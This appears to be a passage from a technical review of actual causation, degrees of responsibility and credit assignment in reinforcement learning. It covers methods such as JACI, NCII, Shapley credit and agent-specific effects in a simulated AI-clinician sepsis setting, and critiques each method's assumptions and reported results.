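Their definition, functional actual cause, starts by dividing all possible states into regions and labelling each region with a set of variables. In the region labelled "pusher", any two states with the pusher in the same place must have the same outcome, wherever the obstacle is. The states in which the obstacle is close enough to interfere go into another region, labelled "pusher and obstacle". Chuck and colleagues call such regions invariant preimages. Formally, a region with label X is an invariant preimage of the outcome Y if, for any two states s and s′ in it that agree on X,

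f(s, u) = f(s′, u)

where f is the equation for Y and u is the noise. In a state s, X = x is then a functional actual cause of the outcome if it meets four conditions:

- Occurrence: X = x and the outcome both happened.
- Contrastive necessity: some other value of X would have changed the outcome, perhaps with other facts held fixed. This is the dependence condition of the HP definition.
- Functional sufficiency: s lies in the region labelled X.
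- Global minimality: no other valid division of the states has a lower cost, where the cost is the number of states in each region times the number of variables in its label, summed over the regions.

Functional sufficiency excludes the distant obstacle from the cause. When the obstacle is at 20, the state lies in the "pusher" region, so the pusher's position alone is the cause. When the obstacle is at 51, the state lies in the other region, and the positions of the pusher and the obstacle together cause the block to stop short. Without the minimality condition, we could label every state with every variable, including irrelevant ones.

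In a smaller example from the same paper, a mover can be in cells 0 to 3 and an obstacle in cells 0 to 2. The mover advances one cell unless the obstacle is in the next cell. The obstacle stops the mover in two of the 12 possible states. If we label those two "mover and obstacle" and the other ten "mover", the cost is 2 × 2 + 10 × 1 = 14.

But in an appendix, Chuck and colleagues show a division with a lower cost, 12, that gives every state a single variable and produces absurd results. When an obstacle in cell 1 stops a mover in cell 0, the mover's position counts as the only cause. When the obstacle is in cell 2 and the mover advances freely from 0 to 1, the obstacle counts as the only cause. The four conditions allow this division because they compare states only within a region, so putting two states in different regions avoids a comparison that would rule the division out.

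To rule out such divisions, Chuck and colleagues add a condition called soft sufficiency. When the labelled variables keep their actual values and the others take every possible value, the outcome may change in at most a share α₀ of the cases. Changing the obstacle's position alters the outcome in one case out of three if the mover is free to leave cell 0, and in two out of three if the obstacle is in the way. A limit of 0.4 therefore allows the label "mover" in the first situation but not in the second, and it gives the sensible division with a cost of 14. With a limit of 0.6, the obstacle alone becomes the cause when it stops a mover in cell 1. The method doesn't require anyone to rank the possible worlds, but its verdicts still depend on the choice of α₀.

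### Two switches and one light

A staircase light often has a switch at each end of the stairs, and flipping either one turns the light on or off. Suppose the light is on when exactly one switch is up, so its state is the exclusive-or of the two switches. The light depends on both switches in all four states, so there is no independence to exploit, and the HP definition counts each switch as a cause.

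Chuck and colleagues searched all possible divisions for this case and found two with the same minimal cost. With the upstairs and downstairs switches as the two variables, they name these causes:

| Switches | Light | Cause in one division | Cause in the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both down | Off | Upstairs switch | Downstairs switch |
| Both up | Off | Upstairs switch | Downstairs switch |
| Only upstairs up | On | Downstairs switch | Upstairs switch |
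| Only downstairs up | On | Downstairs switch | Upstairs switch |

Minimal divisions are therefore not unique. Each of these two divisions is also hard to accept on its own, because it attributes the light being on to one switch and the light being off to the other, although the switches work identically. The invariance condition allows this because the two states in each region have the labelled switch in different positions, so there is no pair of states to compare.

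Chuck and colleagues regard the tie as a real ambiguity. They argue that if an outcome can depend on several things, any one of them could be the cause, and that older definitions can also return several minimal causes. Together, the two divisions match the HP definition, under which each switch is a cause. The same approach works for Suzy and Billy's rocks, where more than a dozen divisions tie and, whenever both children throw, every one includes either Suzy's throw or Suzy's hit as a cause. But this defence requires a list of all the ties, and a learning algorithm that settles on one division will credit one switch and ignore the other.

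A soft-sufficiency limit of 0.4 would remove the tie between the switches. Flipping the unlabelled switch changes the light in half of the cases, so no single-switch label would be allowed, and both switches together would be the cause in every state, which seems a better answer. But the published verdicts on the switches then require a looser limit than those on the mover, unless we hold the other variable fixed in only one of the two examples.

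### Learning the regions from data

An exhaustive search works only for tiny worlds, since even 12 states can be divided up in more than four million ways. *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes* (2026), which defines differently which state variables are causes, has a similar limitation because its method must first analyse the whole MDP.

For larger worlds, Chuck and colleagues propose Joint Optimization for Actual Cause Inference (JACI), which trains two neural networks on recorded steps. The first takes in the state and marks each variable with a 1 or a 0. The second predicts the outcome from only the variables marked 1. Training minimizes the sum over all recorded steps of

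(number of variables marked 1) + β × (prediction error)

Marking a distant obstacle adds 1 to this total without improving the prediction, so the first network learns to leave it out. When the obstacle is in the way, leaving it out makes the prediction worse, and β determines how much the worse prediction counts.

The two networks have to learn together. If the first learns too quickly, it can get stuck marking everything or nothing, so Chuck and colleagues start it at a tenth of the second network's learning rate. They also reduce the pressure to leave variables out while predictions are still poor. The first network's design encourages contrastive necessity, but JACI doesn't test for it by changing a variable and seeing whether the outcome changes, because such tests with an imperfect model would have made training unstable.

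They tested JACI in three kinds of simulated world. In Random Vectors, each variable is a list of numbers, and a hidden rule decides at each step whether other variables affect the outcome. There are no positions in this world, so a method can't succeed by assuming that nearby objects matter. In Mini-Breakout, a ball bounces off a paddle and three bricks. In 2D Robot Pushing, a pusher moves a block around three obstacles. The rival methods looked at how sensitive a prediction was to tiny changes in each variable (gradients), at the attention weights of a network, or at what happened to the prediction when random values replaced a variable. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers about which variables were causes:

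| World | JACI | Gradients | Attention | Random replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random Vectors, one possible cause | 3.6 | 8.8 | 48 | 42 |
| Random Vectors, three possible causes | 4.5 | 41 | 47 | 44 |
| Random Vectors, one cause that rarely acts | 0.2 | 2.1 | 9.9 | 7.7 |
| 2D Robot Pushing | 13 | 22 | 39 | 41 |
| Mini-Breakout | 3.6 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

JACI did best everywhere, even though Chuck and colleagues used the best threshold for each of the other methods. The third row is easier than it looks because the possible cause acts less than 10% of the time, so a method that never identified it as a cause would be wrong less than 10% of the time.

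The pushing result is also less impressive than it looks. The pusher touches the block in fewer than one step in ten, but Chuck and colleagues resampled the test data so that interactions made up half of it. If JACI were wrong 13% of the time both with and without an interaction, and interactions occurred in 10% of steps, it would correctly flag 8.7% of all steps and wrongly flag 11.7%, so more than half of its detections would be false alarms.

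Methods like JACI also assume that outcomes are independent of most variables in most states. Pandaram, Hollenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Sparsity*, checked this in eight simulated control tasks, including a running cheetah and a finger that spins an object. They used the simulator's equations to calculate how a tiny change in each variable would affect every variable at the next step. In four of the tasks, every variable affected every other at some point. In the other four, 5% to 19% of the possible effects never appeared. But many effects appeared and disappeared, often when the finger touched the object or the cheetah's feet touched the ground.

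This supports looking for independence state by state instead of once for the whole task. An ordinary neural network trained to predict the next state recovered very little of this independence, which suggests that a method has to look for it explicitly. *SPARTAN* (2024) does so by penalizing a Transformer network for letting too many objects influence each prediction. However, the evidence from Pandaram and colleagues is limited because their data came from trained agents, which may avoid many of the possible states. They also considered only tiny changes, so an obstacle just short of touching the block would count as having no effect on it.

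### Taking the object away

In their 2025 paper, Chuck and colleagues replaced the search for regions with a single comparison. Object i interacts with object j at a given step if

p(s′ⱼ | s) ≠ p(s′ⱼ | s without i)

where s′ⱼ is the next state of j that actually occurred. They call the imagined state without i a null counterfactual. If we remove the obstacle at 20, the block still moves to 52, so the two don't interact. If the obstacle had been at 51 and had stopped the block, removing it would have made a difference. The test ignores every other place the obstacle could have been, so it avoids the permissiveness of the HP definition without dividing up the states.

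Null Counterfactual Interaction Inference (NCII) trains a network to predict each object's next state from any subset of the other objects. To test whether object i interacted with another object, it predicts that object's next state with and without i, then compares the log-probabilities that the two predictions assign to what happened. In the experiments, this counted as an interaction only if removing i lowered the log-probability by more than 1, making the observed movement more than about 2.7 times less likely. A second network learns to reproduce the results of these tests, and NCII uses its outputs to choose which objects to leave out when it trains the first network again.

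The predictions of what would happen without an object are reliable only if the training data contain runs in which objects are missing. Such runs are easy to produce in an artificial world, but a robot's workshop usually contains the same objects every day. *VOID* (2026), a system that deletes objects from videos along with their effects on other things, has the same requirement. Its training data include scenes simulated twice from the same starting conditions, once with the object and once without it.

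For their simulated physical tasks, Chuck and colleagues instead trained a model to predict each object's next state from its current state alone. Wherever this model predicted well, they assumed that nothing else was affecting the object, and randomly treated other objects as missing. This assumption is reasonable for a ball rolling across an empty floor, but it fails when a pusher presses a block against an obstacle. The block stays still, just as it would have done by itself, so the network can learn that the block would stay still without the obstacle, although the pusher would have moved it.

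NCII still made fewer mistakes than JACI. The table gives the percentage of wrong answers, again on test data in which half of the cases were interactions:

| World | NCII | JACI |
|---|---|---|
| Random relationships, six variables | 25.1 | 27.3 |
| Colliding shapes, two objects | 4.5 | 15.3 |
| Colliding shapes, six objects | 7.4 | 30.6 |
| Air hockey | 11.3 | 16.9 |
| Robot arm pushing a block | 5.1 | 6.2 |
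| Robot arm in a kitchen | 7.2 | 19.7 |

The differences in the first and fifth rows are small compared with the variation between training runs. In the physical tasks, an answer counted as correct if it matched the simulator's record of contacts, so a touch that moved nothing still counted as an interaction.

NCII removes one object at a time, so it can miss causes when an outcome is overdetermined. If two obstacles stand side by side and either would have stopped the block, removing one changes nothing, so NCII detects no interaction between the block and either obstacle. Under the formal definition in the paper's appendix, the pair can count as a joint cause, but the algorithm doesn't test pairs.

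Removing an object can also start new chains of events. *Deterministic Event-Graph Substrates as World Models for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2026) discusses this problem in videos of colliding objects. If one ball kept two others apart, removing it may let them collide, but the record doesn't contain that collision. As a guess, the paper proposes treating any two objects that both hit the removed one as candidates for a new collision. NCII mostly avoids the problem because it looks only one step ahead.

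An object could also have been different without being absent. *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026) tests video models on 2,832 altered scenes. In each scene, a simulator deletes, moves or resizes one object, or changes its mass. Deleting a crate can show that it stopped a block, but to find out whether the crate would have stopped the block if it had been empty, we have to keep the crate and lower its mass.

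### From interactions to better learning

Chuck and colleagues built NCII for their filter, Hindsight Relabeling using Interactions (HInt), which relabels a failed run only if the robot affected the target object. HInt draws an arrow for every interaction at every step and checks for a chain of arrows from one of the robot's actions to the target. It would relabel a failed run in which the robot hit a ball into the target block, but not one in which the robot only watched somebody else move the block.

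A chain of interactions from an action to an outcome doesn't prove that the action made a difference. If a robot lightly taps a ball that is already rolling towards a block, a chain connects the robot to the block, but the ball would have hit the block anyway. Such cases matter less for learning than for assigning responsibility, since a few unhelpful runs in the training data do little harm.

HInt reduces the amount of experience needed by up to four times, but it saves less computing time. For the colliding shapes, training for 50 million steps took 62 hours with learned interactions and 23 hours with ordinary relabelling. At those speeds, a fourfold saving in steps would make training only about one and a half times faster. HInt is more attractive for a physical robot, where each step takes real time and wears out the machine.

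### What it would mean for an action to be absent

We can imagine a room without a crate, but it is less clear what a step without an action would be. Chuck and colleagues define null states only for parts of the state, such as objects. We could extend the idea to actions in at least three ways, and each asks a different question:

- Set the command to zero. In the colliding-shapes task, an action is a force, so a moving ball with a zero command keeps coasting. In the task with a robot arm pushing a block, an action is a change in the position of the hand, so a zero command tells the hand to stay where it is.
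- Remove the robot. This tests whether its body made a difference, which can happen without any movement. A parked robot that stops a rolling ball passes the test, even if its motors are off.
- Hide the action from the model. As with the normal branch of Corcoll and colleagues' network, the comparison is then with the average behaviour in the training data.

Chuck and colleagues use the third option only to find which object the robot controls directly. They train two models for each object, one with the action as an input and one without, and choose the object whose predictions improve most with the action included. This works for identifying the robot's own hand, but using it to test a single action would bring back the problem of habit.

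*WhatIf* (2026), a model for robots that handle objects, predicts what would have happened under a specific replacement action, rather than under the action's absence. It keeps the inferred physical conditions the same and recomputes which objects would have affected which. This is Pearl's three-step procedure, and somebody must choose the replacement. If a robot arm pushed a cup off a table, replacing the push with a slower one may give a different answer from replacing it with no movement, and neither replacement is the true absence of the push.

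### Normality or only frequency?

Chuck and colleagues present functional actual cause as a way to formalize normality, and in some cases it gives the result we want. In one of their examples, a rocket launches if either of two thrusters fires, unless a bird is at position 500 of 1,001, where it knocks out the wiring. Both thrusters fire, and the bird is at position 200. Under the HP definition, the bird's position is a cause of the launch, but under functional actual cause, only the thrusters are.

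The definition is based on whether the outcome depended on the bird in the region that contains the actual state, not just on how often something happens. If the bird had been at 500, its position would have been a cause of the failed launch, however rarely birds go there. The size of the regions also matters, and the cost formula counts every possible state equally, including states that never occur. Chuck and colleagues suggest weighting states by their probability but leave this to future work.

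JACI already does something similar because it adds up the cost over recorded steps, and common states appear more often in the records. This is a problem because the definition is supposed to favour unusual events as causes. Interactions made up as little as 0.01% of the steps in some of the 2025 paper's tasks, and a network trained on such data is likely to fail to detect them. Both papers therefore make likely interactions more common in the training data.

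Probabilities still wouldn't represent what someone was supposed to do. In another example from Chuck and colleagues, a chatbot repeats whatever number a user types, unless an engineer takes the one action out of a thousand that crashes it. The user types something offensive and the bot repeats it. Under the HP definition, the engineer's action is a cause, because crashing the bot would have prevented the output. Only the user is a cause under the new definition, which Chuck and colleagues consider the sensible result.

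The verdict that the engineer's inaction was not a cause is sensible if the engineer had no reason to watch the conversation. If the engineer's job was to stop offensive output, most people would want to call doing nothing part of the cause, but the verdict stays the same because the equations and the possible states are the same in both cases. The null counterfactual doesn't distinguish the cases either. If we remove the engineer, the bot still repeats the message, just as the neighbour's flowers would still have died if there had been no neighbour.

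The verdict can change with how we describe the engineer's options, regardless of the engineer's duties. Suppose we describe the engineer as having two options, to crash the bot or not, instead of a thousand actions, and use a soft-sufficiency limit of 0.4. Changing the engineer's choice now alters the output in half of the cases instead of one in a thousand, so the user's message is no longer sufficient by itself and the engineer becomes part of the cause.

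## How much each action contributed

The definitions of actual cause sort events into causes and non-causes, but people often want to know how much each cause mattered. In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern give the example of an election in which each person who voted for the winner is less responsible for the victory if the result is 11–0 than if it is 6–5.

The degree of responsibility measures, from 0 to 1, how close an event came to deciding the outcome. Triantafyllou and colleagues apply it to agents in a decision process by considering every cause that includes at least one of the agent's actions. For each such cause, let k be the total number of actions in the cause and its contingency, and m the number of the agent's actions in the cause. The agent's degree of responsibility is the largest value of m/k across these causes, or 0 if it has no action in any cause.

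In the 6–5 election, changing one vote changes the result, so each of the six voters on the winning side has a degree of responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election, six votes have to change, so each voter's degree is 1/6. Two robots that together push a box that either could move alone get 1/2 each, but they get 1 each if the box is too heavy for one robot. The degrees don't have to add up to 1, because sometimes several agents could each have prevented the outcome.

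Chockler and Halpern define blame separately, as the expected degree of responsibility given the agent's beliefs. A voter who thought 6–5 and 11–0 were equally likely would have degree of blame 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/6 = 7/12, whatever the actual result.

There is some evidence that people judge responsibility in a similar way. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) describes an experiment by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which people worked in groups to count triangles. Chockler and Halpern's model predicted participants' judgements better than either a simple counterfactual test or a model that holds each person responsible for how far off their own count was.

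### Lowering the score with bad backups

Under this definition, an agent can be less responsible for an outcome if it is more determined to bring it about. In the earlier example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and succeeds at the first. If the assassin's policy was to try only once, the first poisoning is a cause by itself and the degree of responsibility is 1. If the policy was to try again whenever the water is clean, we also have to hold the second action fixed, so k is 2 and the degree falls to 1/2. With 99 later chances, it would be 1/100. Similarly, the robot that would have kept pushing for ten steps gets only 1/10 for the push that moved the box.

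The assassin did the same thing and the victim died in the same way under each of these policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore exclude the agent's own actions in the contingency from k, so the assassin and the robot each have a degree of 1 no matter how many backups they had.

This correction doesn't cover backups that belong to somebody else. If a separate controller stands ready to push the box, its inaction counts towards k and the main program has responsibility 1/2. If we treat the program and the controller as one agent, that agent has responsibility 1. A manufacturer could therefore halve its program's responsibility by arguing that the backup is a separate agent.

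### Counting every cause

Chockler and Halpern's degree depends only on the cause that gives the agent its highest score. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a family of measures that take a weighted average over all the pairs of a cause and a witness:

Σ b × (m/k′) / Σ b

Here b is the weight of a pair, and k′ is k without the agent's own actions in the contingency. Different weights give different measures. We can count each cause once, count it once for every alternative action that works, or count every pair. We can also weight each pair by how much it would have improved the result.

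The 0–0 draw in Goofspiel, the bidding card game, shows how much the choice matters. Its 19 pairs give the two agents these degrees of responsibility for not winning:

| Measure | Matcher | High-low player |
|---|---|---|
| Chockler and Halpern | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each cause counts once | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Each cause and alternative counts once | 0.45 | 0.51 |
| Every pair counts | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Pairs weighted by improvement | 0.29 | 0.66 |

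The matcher gets 1 in the top row because changing its first card alone would have won the game. The high-low player had more ways to win and could have won by more, so its responsibility increases down the table. The top row measures how close an agent came to deciding the result. The other rows are closer to measuring the agent's share of all the ways the team could have won. In those rows, an agent that could have prevented a disaster with one action gets a lower score whenever another agent also had ways to prevent it.

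The scores also depend on the definition of cause. When Triantafyllou and colleagues corrected the causes that broke their two requirements, the largest total change in the two agents' degrees of responsibility in any game was between 50% and 112%, depending on the measure. The total adds both agents' changes, so it could have been at most 200%. Triantafyllou and colleagues report the largest changes to show how unfair the result could be, and we can't infer the change in a typical game from them.

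Moving ineligible actions from the cause to the contingency changed Chockler and Halpern's measure more than it changed the others. Removing non-minimal causes changed it less than the others, in only one game out of 250, probably because a cause with superfluous actions has a larger k and so rarely gives an agent its highest score.

### Dividing a reward between actions

An action's degree of responsibility depends on how many actions would have to change, not on how large the effect is. An action that lost the agent a thousand points gets the same degree as one that lost it a single point, if each was a but-for cause. Learning algorithms need a measure in units of reward. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the return of a run among its actions.

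They start by measuring the contribution of a set of actions, Z. Replay the run, but replace every action in Z with one from a baseline policy. At the other steps, the agent repeats its recorded action if it is in the recorded state, and otherwise follows its own policy. The contribution of Z is the actual return minus the return of the replay:

f(Z) = Y − Y(Z)

To divide the total between single actions, they use the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing the winnings of a team. Put the actions in a random order and replace them one at a time. Each time, record how much the contribution grows. An action's credit is its average over all possible orders. With T actions, the credit for action t is

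φ(t) = Σ [|Z|! (T − |Z| − 1)! / T!] × [f(Z and t) − f(Z)], summing over sets Z that don't include t

|Z| is the number of actions in Z, and the factor in front is the probability that exactly the actions in Z come before t. The credits always add up to the difference between the actual return and the return under the baseline policy.

Suppose an agent flips two switches, either of which opens a door, and the open door is worth 1. The baseline is to leave the switches alone, and the agent flips the second switch whatever happened to the first. Replacing one flip changes nothing, so f is 0 for each flip, but replacing both keeps the door closed, so f is 1 for the pair. If we replace the flips one at a time, the second one replaced gets all the credit. Each flip is second in one of the two orders, so its average credit is 1/2. Chockler and Halpern's measure also gives each flip 1/2.

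The two measures disagree if we rewire the door:

| The door is open if | Chockler and Halpern, each flip | Shapley credit, each flip |
|---|---|---|
| At least one switch is up | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both switches are up | 1 | 1/2 |
| The switches are in the same position | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, each flip was necessary, but the credits have to add up to 1. We therefore can't tell from Shapley credit whether either flip would have been enough or both were needed. Chockler and Halpern's measure is the better choice for finding out whether a single agent could have prevented an accident.

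### What the credit is supposed to satisfy

Li and colleagues list four requirements for assigning credit:

- Causal admissibility: an action that didn't cause the outcome gets no credit.
- Causal power: an action that did cause it gets some credit, positive or negative.
- Causal normality: of two actions with equal effects, the one whose alternatives are more probable under the baseline gets more credit.
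- Causal effect scaling: with the same baseline, a larger effect brings more credit.

They present a proof that Shapley credit meets all four requirements, but the argument for causal power has a gap. They show that if an action makes a difference to some set, at least one term of the sum is nonzero, and conclude that the sum is nonzero too. This doesn't follow, because positive and negative terms can cancel. In the last row of the table, replacing one flip closes the door and replacing the other opens it again, so each flip gets 1/2 − 1/2 = 0, although each was a but-for cause of the door being open. We could defend the zeros because the door would also have been open if the agent had touched neither switch, but that defense is a reason to drop the causal power requirement.

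Causal admissibility depends on what we count as a cause. Suppose a robot keeps pushing a box until it has moved, then waits. If we replace the robot's actions with waiting, the box stays put only when we replace all ten. Shapley credit therefore gives each action 1/10, including the nine steps on which the robot waited next to a box that had already moved. Triantafyllou and colleagues objected to the same result when the but-for test treated the assassin's second action as part of the cause of death.

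### How the baseline changes the credit

If the baseline policy flips each switch half the time, the door that either switch can open would have opened anyway with probability 3/4, so the credit for each flip falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

Li and colleagues give a longer example in DoorKey, a small grid where an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the next room. The best route takes 13 steps. When credit is measured against random actions, nearly every step gets about the same amount, since one mistake can ruin the run. Credit declines after the door opens because even a random agent has some chance of reaching the goal from there.

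The second baseline walks straight towards the goal and ignores walls. It would have taken the same steps as the agent after the door opened, so those steps get almost no credit. Picking up the key, unlocking the door and finding the way around the first room share the credit equally. Picking up the key brings no immediate reward, but under both baselines it gets about as much credit as unlocking the door.

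Li and colleagues use the agent's current policy as the baseline for training, which brings back the problem of habit. Once the agent has learned the best policy, the credits in a run add up to zero on average, no matter how well the agent performs.

### Does luck get any credit?

The main test in the paper is a task called SkillLuck, in which the agent's first action leads to one of two branches. On the skill branch, the last action decides whether the agent earns 1 or 0. On the luck branch, a fair coin decides regardless of what the agent does, so the last action there should get no credit.

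That depends on whether the replay reuses the recorded coin toss or makes a new one. Li and colleagues assume independent noise, so they reuse the recorded result only if both the state and the action match the recording, and otherwise draw a new one. If the coin is tossed at the last step, changing the last action therefore means tossing it again.

We can work out the effect in a version with only two actions, each chosen at random, and the same random policy as the baseline:

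| Run | Return | Credit for first action | Credit for last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill branch, right last action | 1 | 1/8 | 3/8 |
| Luck branch, coin wins | 1 | 3/16 | 3/16 |
| Luck branch, coin loses | 0 | −3/16 | −3/16 |

The last action on the luck branch gets credit for a win and blame for a loss, and these average to zero. In a single run, the first action gets more credit for choosing the luck branch and winning than for choosing the skill branch and winning. If we kept the coin's result fixed when changing only the last action, that action would get zero credit or blame in every run.

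In the version of SkillLuck that Li and colleagues used for training, the luck branch pays out at step 2 of 100, so changing the last action doesn't toss the coin again. But they also add random noise to every reward, and changing the last action redraws the noise at that step, so the last action gets exactly zero credit in each run only when they turn the noise off. The action at step 2 also does nothing, but changing it tosses the coin again, so it too gets credit or blame in single runs.

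In an example in the paper's appendix, the agent receives 100 if a coin lands heads, plus 1 if it takes a certain action. Li and colleagues keep the coin's result fixed when they compare the action with the alternative, so the action's credit is exactly 1 in every run. Under their main assumption, the coin would be tossed again for the alternative, and the credit would be 51 after heads and −49 after tails.

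Correct averages are enough for training, since a learning algorithm adds up many runs, but they can't establish whether an agent deserves credit for one particular win.

### Results in training

Li and colleagues built the credits into proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard learning algorithm, and added a memory that replays the highest-credit parts of past runs. They compared this version with ordinary PPO, an older algorithm called REINFORCE and eight methods designed for assigning credit.

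Each method had 50 training runs on SkillLuck, each lasting up to 3,000 episodes. Without added noise, several other methods did at least as well as the new one. When the noise had a standard deviation of 3, against a reward of at most 1, the new method did best, while PPO and REINFORCE failed. The new method needed at most a quarter as many episodes as the others, but each episode took twice as many simulated steps because of the replay.

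In a related task that isolates the effect of noise more clearly, only the first of 100 actions matters, and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. Across 1,000 training runs, the new method always learned the right action, while REINFORCE succeeded about 58% of the time and PPO about 5%.

Combinatorial Lock tests whether credit reaches early actions. The agent earns a reward of 1 if it makes the correct choice at every step of a chain, but it can leave at any point for a smaller reward, worth at most half as much. All methods started with one recording of a perfect run, so they didn't have to find the solution by chance. Only the new method still worked on chains longer than 10 steps, and every other method had failed by 15. The new method failed if either the special memory or the credits were removed.

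This result is less impressive if simulation takes a lot of compute. The new method learned in fewer episodes, but it used 16 replays per episode and didn't save simulated steps overall. It also performed worse on the longest chains, because replacing several actions at random almost always breaks the chain. And it needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, so it can't learn directly on most physical robots.

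### Other ways to separate skill from luck

Three of the rival methods try to avoid replays by using what the agent learns later in the run. Li and colleagues argue that each misses some causes or the size of their effects.

Hindsight credit assignment measures how much more likely the agent's action becomes once we know a later state. An action gets a lot of credit if it was unlikely beforehand but we can infer from the final state that the agent must have taken it. The method fails on SkillLuck because both branches end with the same observation, so we can't tell from the final state which branch the agent chose.

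COCOA, a method from 2023, measures how much an action raised the probability of a later event, usually a reward. Under a random policy, both branches of SkillLuck lead to a reward half the time, so the first action gets no credit, even on a run where the agent chose the skill branch and then made the right last move. The ordinary advantage has the same weakness. Li and colleagues attribute this to the methods scoring each action separately, without counting what later actions can add to it.

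The third rival is counterfactual credit assignment. *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Mesnard, Weber and colleagues, 2021) introduces it with the example of Alice, who plays football in a new town. Alice plays badly, but Megan, a teammate she has never met, turns out to be excellent and scores the winning goal. A simple learning algorithm would make Alice more likely to repeat everything she did. Subtracting the expected result doesn't help much, because before the match Alice could only guess that her team had a 50% chance of winning.

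After the match, we know how good Megan is. We would expect a team with her to win, so if we include her skill in the baseline, Alice gets almost no credit for the victory. Including Megan's skill is legitimate because Alice's play didn't affect it.

In general, the method subtracts a baseline, which is the return we would expect given the state and a summary of the rest of the run. The summary must not contain information about the agent's action. If it were the action itself, for example, the baseline would include the action's whole effect and leave no credit for it. Mesnard and colleagues prove that if the summary is independent of the action, the agent still learns in the right direction on average, and the estimated advantages vary no more between runs than ordinary ones. They also show that hindsight credit assignment follows from a more general formula, in which the summary may contain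 information about the action and a correction factor compensates for it. This factor can make the estimates noisier.

According to Li and colleagues, counterfactual credit assignment only partly meets the requirements of admissibility, power and scaling, and doesn't meet normality. But with an ideal summary, it would handle luck better than their own method. On the luck branch, the summary could include the result of the coin toss, since the last action doesn't affect it. The baseline would then equal the reward, and the last action would get exactly zero credit in every run. In practice, an agent has to learn the summary from data, and much of what happens later depends on both luck and the action. If Alice's passes helped Megan play well, we can't simply put Megan's performance into the baseline.

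### Effects that pass through other agents

An action's effect can depend on how others react to it. Suppose an AI system recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override them. Another recommendation might have saved the patient because the treatment was better, or because it would have prompted the clinician to step in. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-Specific Effects*, separate these possibilities by comparing three versions of the run:

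1. In the first, the AI makes the other recommendation and everybody responds to it.
2. The second is the actual run.
3. In the third, the AI's recommendation is the actual one, but from then on the clinician acts as in the first version and the AI acts as in the second.

The difference in outcome between the third version and the actual run is the clinician-specific effect. In the third version, the clinician has to act as in the first version, not just respond to the new recommendation with everything else unchanged, because some clinicians may ignore the AI's advice but take over whenever the patient is in critical condition. A different treatment would still affect what these clinicians do by changing the patient's condition, and an older method that blocks this route would show no effect.

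In simulated cases where treatment failed, many of the AI's alternative actions would have worked largely through the clinician. At a clinician trust level of 0.6 (1 means never overriding the AI), close to 40% of the alternatives that would have raised the chance of success by more than 0.8 had a clinician-specific effect above 0.75. The average effect through the clinician fell as trust increased, reaching zero when the clinician accepted every AI action. The older method still found an effect in that case, even though the clinician did nothing.

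### Splitting the total

The next step is to divide an action's whole effect between the other agents and the environment. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, do this with three outcomes. Let Y₀ be the actual outcome, and Y₁ the outcome if the action had been different and everybody had responded. Let Y₂ be the outcome if the action had stayed the same but all later actions had been those of the altered run. Then

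Y₁ − Y₀ = (Y₂ − Y₀) + (Y₁ − Y₂)

The first bracket is the effect that passes through later actions, including those of the agent whose action we changed. The second is the effect that passes through the environment.

In one simulated sepsis case, the clinician followed the AI's recommendation at step 10 and the treatment failed. If the clinician had overridden it and given drugs that raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of succeeding. Of this 0.82 effect, 0.374 (45.6%) comes from how the AI and the clinician would have acted afterwards, and the other 0.446 (54.4%) comes from the change in the patient's condition.

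Triantafyllou and colleagues use the Shapley value again to divide the first part between the two agents, and the AI gets the larger share. They suggest using the result to assign blame. A clinician should be able to predict how a treatment affects the patient, but perhaps not how an unfamiliar AI system will react later. Leaving out the AI's reactions reduces the clinician's share of the blame for the decision at step 10 from 100% to 73.5%.

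This method divides the environment's part of the effect among the patient's later states by measuring how much we would learn about that part from the chance events at each step. In the sepsis case, nearly all the uncertainty disappears once we know what would have happened at step 13. An investigator can use this result to decide which moment to examine. But because the method measures uncertainty, it gives no breakdown when nothing in the process is random.

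The Shapley value is needed because the agents' separate effects don't sum to their joint effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues tested 8,728 alternative actions that would each have raised the chance of success by at least 0.8 in one of 600 failed treatments. The sum of the AI-specific and clinician-specific effects differed from the joint effect by up to 95%.

The first split, between agents and environment, has a similar problem, though the formula doesn't show it. Suppose a different treatment would have saved the patient only if the clinician had also changed the later doses to suit it. Changing the later doses alone achieves nothing, so Y₂ = Y₀ and the formula attributes the whole effect to the environment. Changing the treatment first and keeping the actual doses would also achieve nothing, and the same reasoning would then attribute the whole effect to the agents. The Shapley value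 averages the two orders, so it would attribute half the effect to each.

An agent that only gives instructions can also be assigned none of the effect. In another experiment, a language model told two simulated robots which objects to deliver and where. Triantafyllou and colleagues made one robot pick up a green object instead of a pink one, and the language model responded by sending it to a different destination. Their method attributed all of the effect that passed through agents to the robot and none to the language model, because the model's instructions change nothing when the robots' actions are held fixed. This would be a strange way to judge the language model's contribution, since the robots were trained to follow its instructions.

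All these numbers also depend on an assumed order of the possible states and actions, in which a higher noise value never leads to an earlier state or action. As we saw with states laid out along a line, a different order can change the answer about what would have happened. In a task where Triantafyllou and colleagues knew the true order, using a wrong one often made the estimates much less accurate. They didn't know the true order for the sepsis simulator, but the average effects followed similar trends under five other orders chosen at random. This supports the general pattern but not the exact percentages for one patient.

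## Causing harm

The tests for a cause work the same way whether the outcome is good or bad. When somebody gets hurt, we also want to know whether the agent harmed them, and a designer may want to train the agent not to harm people. An agent can cause a bad outcome without harming anyone. For example, a surgeon who gives a dying patient two more years is a cause of the patient dying when they do, but hasn't harmed them. Two groups proposed formal definitions of harm in 2022, and they disagree about what to compare the outcome with.

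### Harm compared with a default action

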